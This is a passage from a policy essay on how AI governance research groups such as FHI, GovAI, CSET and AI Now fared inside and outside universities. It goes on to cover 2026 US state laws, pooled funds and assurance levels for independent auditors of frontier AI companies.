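In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff said the request was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting research ahead of relations with the university. The institute also considered moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving Oxford, but staff valued the Oxford connection and none of the plans succeeded.

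In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which concluded that August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s closing statement, the faculty decided late that year not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. It closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university attributed the closure to a lack of capacity to manage FHI and denied any link to the email. Oxford said publicly only that it regularly reviews how it organises research.

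Most of the detailed accounts come from people who worked at the institute, and the magazine that published Ough's article also receives money from Open Philanthropy. Sandberg, one of these insiders, nevertheless concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, outlasted FHI in the same faculty, which suggests that the faculty's rules were not the only problem.

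Because Oxford made dismissal very difficult, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. This let it take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that the faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone, by letting the contracts run out.

### GovAI leaves Oxford, 2021

GovAI began as research groups at Yale in 2016 and Oxford in 2017, and became FHI's largest team. It left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it did so to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions.

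GovAI gave a more specific reason when it announced the move. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had been offered a senior job at DeepMind, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so it decided to become a nonprofit. It had already been considering this because it would have much less administration and most of its members worked elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, since a group that was happy at Oxford could have looked for another director.

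Dafoe was to help lead the new nonprofit while working for DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that this created a serious conflict of interest, because GovAI studied how governments might regulate companies such as DeepMind. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, that no single sector would hold a majority on its board, and that it did not accept money from private companies. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was running it and Dafoe was an adviser with the title of president. By the 2025 annual report, Dafoe was no longer among its leaders or board members.

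After leaving the university, GovAI relied temporarily on fiscal sponsorship from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, which received and managed money on GovAI's behalf. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $2.5 million over two years through this arrangement, and later another $3 million, according to Good Ventures. GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation.

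GovAI has grown quickly since. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. It moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned a Washington office for 2026. Coefficient Giving still supports it, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors.

GovAI also works closely with the companies it studies. In 2025 its researchers advised frontier companies on their safety policies. They also criticised a common clause in those policies that lets a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model. The advice gives GovAI some influence over the rules in-house evaluators apply. GovAI refuses company money, which removes one reason to soften its criticism, but some of its fellows later take jobs at these companies.

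### AI Now leaves New York University, 2022

Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* (2022), a directory entry, describes AI Now as an interdisciplinary centre at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. AI Now was founded in 2017 and became independent in mid-2022. Its own history gives the date of the move but not the reason.

The most visible change at AI Now was in its role. It now calls itself a policy research institute and works with a coalition of allies, looking for moments when research can influence a decision. In October 2026 one of its staff testified to the New York City Council, and in November it issued a statement on a bill before Congress. It can campaign more openly than most university centres, but its research is likely to support a position.

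AI Now takes no money from companies, including the technology companies it criticises. Foundations fund its work, and it says they generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects. It has about 20 staff, fellows and advisers, and concentrates on surveillance, corporate power and public accountability. Critics accuse the evaluators of catastrophic risks of neglecting these subjects, among others.

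### CSET inside Georgetown, 2019

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows that a large donor-funded institute can last inside a university. Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research programme, founded it at Georgetown in early 2019. A five-year, $55 million grant recommended by Open Philanthropy paid for it, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

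Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* says the centre chose Georgetown over several other leading universities because of the university's place in Washington's policy world and its commitment to ethics. Matheny thought policymakers' demand for analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. CSET said this money let its researchers choose the most important topics without having to deliver a series of short projects. By the time of the grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

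CSET and FHI had the same main donor, and each grew quickly inside an old university. Their place within those universities probably explains much of why they fared differently. CSET belongs to Georgetown's school of foreign service, which trains diplomats and officials and counts a report as a success if it changes policy. FHI did policy work, biology and computer science in a faculty that mainly rewarded philosophy articles. CSET also had an experienced government manager in charge from the start, whereas Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

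Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, became its interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She then led a review of its strategy. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, a project to map scientific research, and the security and governance of frontier AI.

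CSET's best-known work in 2025 used nearly 3,000 contract awards to show how the Chinese military buys AI from commercial companies. The researchers worked from procurement records, so they did not need a company's permission. The automation of AI research, which Anthropic and METR have argued over, is harder to study from outside AI companies. CSET held a private workshop on it that summer to establish where experts agreed and what further data they needed.

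CSET's large grants covered the years to 2025, so it has had to consider how to fund its work after that. It launched an advisory board in October 2025 and runs a membership programme for supporters, open to both companies and foundations. Company members would make it less dependent on one philanthropy, but some might have a stake in what it writes about export controls or AI regulation.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory, 2019 to 2024

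Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, started the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms. In December 2023 the observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset's owners took it offline.

The Stanford Internet Observatory became a political target because of its research on false claims about the 2020 election and vaccines. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives and demanded its records. Activists sued Stanford and the observatory's researchers, and Stanford spent heavily to defend them.

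In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. Stamos had already stepped back, the university had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and other staff had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. Stanford denied it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and some work, including research on child safety, would continue under new leadership.

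Both causes could have mattered, since donors and administrators may be less willing to renew a project that keeps attracting lawsuits. The university gave its researchers only partial protection. Stanford paid their lawyers, which a small think tank might not have been able to do, but it could also let their contracts expire, as Oxford had done at FHI two months earlier.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

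RAND separated from an aircraft manufacturer in 1948 and then relied mainly on military money for decades. Its AI work has brought it a new kind of funder. Matheny, who had left CSET to work in the White House, became RAND's chief executive in 2022 and expanded its research on AI and biological risks.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on these subjects, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. Critics argued that a donor with strong views about catastrophic AI risk was gaining influence over federal policy through a respected research organisation.

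RAND confirmed that its staff, including Matheny, had helped with the order, and said that it exists to research important subjects and share its expertise with policymakers. That fairly describes RAND's work since the 1940s, and the White House was free to reject its advice. The $15 million was also a small part of RAND's budget of several hundred million dollars.

The reply doesn't address what the public could see. When the air force paid RAND for advice, it was both the funder and the recipient, so nobody needed to ask whose priorities the advice reflected. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a private donor, paid for AI research at RAND, which also helped the White House. This does not show that Open Philanthropy chose any of the order's provisions. RAND could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing its advice and the relevant grants together.

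President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. RAND still had other philanthropic work on AI, including its part in the Canary project with METR, whose tests did not depend on the order.

### Policy research inside the companies

Company policy teams have done some of the most widely cited work on AI's effects. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up. Two of the OpenAI researchers later extended the method to individual employers with Sam Manning of GovAI and others. They found that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workers, and 47% if the company built the models into some of its software.

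The companies have also hired people from the academic groups. Dafoe left Oxford to lead a governance team at DeepMind, and recent GovAI fellows have taken jobs at DeepMind and Anthropic. Inside a company, they can advise on a decision before it becomes public, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the company followed their advice.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for much more capable AI, left in October 2024. He said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and wanted to work on problems that affected the whole industry. OpenAI split up his team and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

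In 2025 Brundage co-founded AVERI, the think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier companies. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. AVERI launched publicly in January 2026 with a team of seven. According to Brundage, some of its staff helped write AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard. His colleague Sean McGregor built BenchRisk, a tool that assesses the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to report on the quality of a company's private tests without revealing the questions.

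Wired reported in December 2025, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on difficult subjects, because it was bringing the technology into the world. A spokesperson said the economics team did rigorous analysis and had widened its work since Chatterji's arrival.

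Outsiders can't judge the allegation by counting papers, because they don't know which studies OpenAI decided not to finish or release. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company, which can act on a problem as well as describe it. But it is a weaker reason for withholding a finding, since governments and workers might want to respond to the problem in ways OpenAI would not choose. In this respect, the economists were in much the same position as in-house safety evaluators.

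### Who gained and who lost

GovAI gained the most from moving. It can now hire whom it wants, and it has more staff and a larger budget than it probably could have had under Oxford's hiring freeze. Oxford lost its largest AI governance team and then FHI, although some former members still work at the university. Toby Ord, for example, studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

The moves changed how young researchers enter the field. FHI had supported doctoral students for years at a time, with supervisors in many disciplines, whereas GovAI's main programme lasts three months. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications and accepted about 80 people. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Short fellowships can supply government institutes and companies with staff much faster than doctorates can, but they give people less time to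 master a discipline or develop views that differ from their hosts'.

Leaving a university has had mixed effects on openness. When American University gave up its military research centre in 1969, the researchers lost colleagues who could read and criticise their work. GovAI and AI Now lost less because they still publish most of their research, so outsiders can argue with it. FHI's colleagues in philosophy had also shown little interest in much of its work. Researchers who joined companies gave up the most openness.

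The field has not gained many more donors as its research has moved between hosts. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, has been a major funder of FHI, GovAI, CSET and RAND's AI work, and it also supports AVERI. People often move between these organisations too. Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then to RAND. Toner runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board with Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both used to work at FHI. Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, was an early member of GovAI's team at Oxford.

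This concentration of funding has had benefits. Academic funders were slow to support research on advanced AI, and a patient donor let FHI and CSET work on it before it became fashionable. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few conditions is worth more to such a group than a larger sum. But this funding also gives one grantmaker a great deal of influence over which questions get studied, and that grantmaker's main backer holds a stake in Anthropic. AI Now, which relies on foundations and studies different harms, is a partial exception.

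A university could in principle reduce this dependence by funding permanent AI policy posts with its own money. Professors in those posts would keep their jobs if a donor lost interest or a politician objected. Most staff at each of the groups described here lacked that protection, even at the groups that spent years inside Oxford, Stanford or Georgetown.

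## Laws and funds that separate the payer from the evaluator

Four American states passed laws on outside AI evaluators in 2026. Most involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems. METR, by contrast, works with Anthropic at the company's invitation. But California and Illinois still let a company choose and pay its evaluator. Some researchers want a pooled fund to choose and pay evaluators instead, though nobody has yet set one up for frontier companies.

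### How an IVO regime would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published a detailed design for such a regime. One of their examples is an AI tutor that an education company builds on a frontier model.

Lawmakers first decide which uses of AI need an outside check, based on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether existing oversight is good enough. A model might need an IVO when it screens job applicants but would not when it drafts emails.

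A designating body then decides who may do the checking. It examines applicants' expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and approves them for particular kinds of work. An IVO that assesses AI tutors for schools would need separate approval to test a model's hacking skills. The designating body does no evaluations itself, since it would then have to judge its own work.

Before testing the tutor, the IVO writes a plan that names the version, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence it needs. The designating body checks that the evidence requests are proportionate. A company that objects to a request has to offer an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the company still doesn't provide the evidence, the IVO can report that it could not reach a conclusion, so the company can't pass by withholding records.

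The company can correct faults, which the IVO then retests, or dispute the findings. The company and the designating body receive the full report, and a regulator or court also receives it if the company has to fix something. Schools, teachers and parents learn what they need to know about the tutor without seeing the model developer's trade secrets. The public gets a statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits.

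The findings apply only to the version and setting that the IVO tested. Regulators, courts and buyers decide what to do about them. The designating body reviews some of each IVO's work, including random samples and cases that attract credible complaints. It can make an IVO redo weak analysis and pay for the extra work, and can withdraw the designation for serious failures.

### What the laws require

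Illinois is the only one of the four states to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law defines a large frontier developer as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

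Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. It must also describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

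The main weakness of the Illinois law is that the company writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. The framework includes the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, so a company with lax thresholds could still get a good report. The audit should catch a company that skips a test it promised, which outsiders can rarely detect now. The law could also miss a very capable model if the developer trained it efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ operations.

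The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company may worry more about a critical public report.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no deadline for the designations themselves, although Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as one. The agency must consider withdrawing a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and security lapses. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and relevant changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to send the state its findings about any model.

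A company that commissions an audit gains a little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from its AI system, the court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Dropping the presumption gave companies less reason to seek an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor.

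A companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who sells audits that companies need to comply with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must join a state register. They may not audit their own work, and people who recently had a relevant job at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job at the company. The final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so it does more to prevent conflicts of interest from past jobs than from possible future ones.

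The register could be expensive for a small field. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $250,000 a year. The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's lobby group, opposed that version in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

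Connecticut is trying the idea on a small scale. Its governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). The consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for a pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies that pass an assessment can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases.

Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible. The state set aside $25,000 for the study, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is probably too little for much original research.

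Two federal proposals would go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have the US centre license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection could persuade small evaluators to take the work, but it would also reduce the legal risk of careless or lenient auditing. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department.

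A dash in the table marks a term missing from the accounts named above.

| Measure | Is assessment compulsory? | Who designates evaluators? | Who pays? | How does it define independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | The assessed company may pay market rates | No payment that depends on the result; no operational or management dependence; freedom from the company's control over conclusions |
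| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Nobody; the same agency keeps the register | The audited company may pay reasonable fees | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work; limits on job moves |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer chooses a competent auditor | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; no payment that depends on the result |
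| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | – | – |
| Virginia HB 797 | No; study only | Nobody | Nobody | Left to the study |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Audits twice a year | Mainly the US centre | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | Commerce Department | – | – |

The same evaluator could count as independent under one definition but not another. Accenture helps clients adopt Claude, and that might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic under AB 1405, which covers business relationships. Illinois law bars only a "financial interest", which it doesn't define.

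The European Union's code of practice covers working conditions, such as testing time and free access to models, in more detail than the California and Illinois laws, which set no minimum time for testing. Tech Policy Press notes that the code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. But the code creates no common fund to choose and pay the assessors.

### Inside a pooled fund

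California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result, but a company can still replace an evaluator whose report it dislikes. A pooled fund would prevent this. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a fund can work when the fee covers the cost of the job and somebody checks the results.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay into a fund in advance. Fees would depend on how much work a company's models require, and a public body would approve the fund's budget. There are precedents for compulsory fees. American drug companies have paid towards government reviews of their products since 1992. Illinois can charge large AI developers for the cost of administering its new law, though this money does not pay for the audits.

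The 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press relies on voluntary contributions. Each leading company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The total would grow as companies invested more, but a company that rented its computers would pay less than one that bought them. A company could also stop paying. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on its platforms, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

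In both plans the fund chooses the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would give the decision to a committee whose members serve fixed terms and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. The committee would compare prices only among bidders with the necessary skills and security, and could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an IVO by showing that it has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise. This gives the committee more discretion than the random assignment used in Gujarat, but few AI evaluators could do every job.

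The Tech Policy Press proposal would also rotate assessors who work with a single company. It would give them a protected way to report interference, and would punish companies that retaliated.

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying an IVO in stages, such as when it finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its final report. The IVO would have to use qualified staff and follow its approved plan. It would not earn more for reaching a favourable result or finding extra faults.

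The fund's administrator would not see the findings, because an administrator who knew that an IVO had embarrassed a powerful company might hesitate to hire it again. The administrator needs to know only that the IVO has completed each stage. This separation would be hard to maintain because the fund would be part of the designating body, which receives every full report. The administrator would also choose and pay the panels that review disputed findings, so it would at least learn which results a company had challenged.

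### An example with invented figures

Suppose three developers spend $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year on general-purpose AI. At 0.05%, they pay the fund $30 million, $15 million and $5 million, or $50 million in total. The administrator divides this among the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| Account | Amount | What it pays for |
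|---|---|---|
| Core verification | $30 million | Regular assessments |
| Protected reserve | $10 million | Repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings |
| Shared methods and new entrants | $5 million | Training and better tests |
| Public reporting | $2 million | Summaries of results across the industry |
| Administration and oversight | $3 million | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits |

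The smallest developer has a new model, and three IVOs bid $1.5 million, $2 million and $2.6 million to assess it. The committee rejects the lowest bidder because its security is weak. The other two bids are equally good, so the committee picks the cheaper one, at $2 million. The winning IVO receives $600,000 after collecting its data, $600,000 for its evidence and $800,000 for the final report.

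The IVO concludes that the model's safeguards are inadequate and still gets its full $2 million. The developer can't recover its $5 million contribution or choose a friendlier IVO next time. When the developer disputes the finding, the fund spends $400,000 from the reserve on a review by a panel of other IVOs. The original IVO can't veto that review.

If the three developers each needed two assessments a year, the core account could spend an average of $5 million per assessment, but it could not also pay for hundreds of assessments of AI school tutors and hiring tools. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies that use AI eventually contribute as well.

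Even a well-paid IVO would learn very little without a legal right to see the developer's records.

### AVERI's assurance levels

The audit framework led by AVERI grades audits by how much they rely on trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, and auditors need more access at each one:

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice, and the framework recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system.
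- **AAL-2** is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation.
- **AAL-3** would leave fewer of the company's claims unchecked and cover more of its systems and internal processes.
- **AAL-4** would require enough access to rule out significant deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and its governance records, and interview staff. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Under the framework, an AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share, but the auditors would need a way to check the summary.

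In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the danger of companies deceiving auditors the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. An AI company could similarly give auditors a safer version of a model than the one its customers or employees use. An auditor that relied on the company's word would probably miss this. Records of computing use could help auditors detect it, because a secret model also needs computers to run on.

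The Illinois law resembles AAL-2 in that its auditors look at the whole company and can read unredacted documents. But they mainly check compliance, which may not require the same depth of testing. A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a change to the model or the company undermines the assumptions behind them.

The framework also calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

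### Who controls the designating body

A company that can't choose its evaluator has more reason to influence the body that approves evaluators. Organisations with an interest in the new market have already helped shape the rules. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed evaluators, as the bill's source. The final law also requires working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies.

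Politicians could capture the designating body too. The White House has already interfered with the US centre, so giving the centre power over licences would give the White House a way to favour or punish evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work so that no single institution sets the rules, applies them and checks the results. They also suggest that the designating body could be outside government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A private body would be safer from a hostile administration, but it might depend more on the industry for money and experts. Dividing the work makes it harder for anyone to control the whole process, but it also creates several small institutions that all need expert staff.

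### Scarce evaluators and missing standards

Compulsory assessment could create more work than qualified evaluators can do. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the shortage will get worse as models improve, because few experts can write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart. They also argue that private firms invest too little in good tests because much of the benefit goes to others. Some of their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and so benefits if people believe they are scarce. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on those data.

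A fund could train evaluators and pay for tests that many IVOs could share, and specialists could form consortia. Illinois's audits begin in 2028 whether or not this has happened. Large accounting and consulting firms could take on the work quickly, but many have little experience with frontier models and some sell AI services.

The standards are also unsettled. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no established equivalent of the rules for financial accounts. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could become a checklist. They would phase in requirements as researchers show which methods work, and make IVOs say when no reliable method exists.

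The lack of standards is a good reason to limit what auditors claim, but a weaker reason to delay all audits. Auditors can already check whether a company ran a promised test, protected its model files or reported an incident. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon is much harder.

### Everyday harm

Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The federal proposals also concentrate on catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus would train evaluators to answer the developers' questions while neglecting the employers, schools and patients who use AI. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

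There are reasons to begin with catastrophes. Nobody can undo a large loss of life, and academics can already study many everyday harms without a company's help. Because there are few evaluators, a very broad mandate could also lead to shallow work on everything.

The criticism applies much less to the other state laws. California's criteria aren't restricted to catastrophic risk, and Connecticut's pilot can assess systems against whatever standards the state sets. But developers have little reason to volunteer for an assessment that might reveal discrimination. A fund that covered both catastrophic and everyday harms would need to reserve money for the everyday ones, or evaluations of the largest developers' models could use most of it.

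### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accuses the leading AI companies of supporting stricter oversight because it would burden their smaller rivals. The Illinois law partly avoids that burden by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit. But a developer just above that line might need almost the same audit as one many times larger, and would pay for it from a much smaller income. A pooled fund could reduce the problem by charging developers according to their size.

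Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a law would barely burden a small competitor, but it would let a large developer keep selling a model with serious faults that fell below that threshold.

Sacks's concern is a good reason to exempt small developers, publish the criteria for IVOs and keep companies off the committees that assign the work. It is a weaker argument for letting companies manage their own safety risks, as he prefers. That would spare smaller developers the cost of an audit, but it would also let the largest ones choose their own evaluators.
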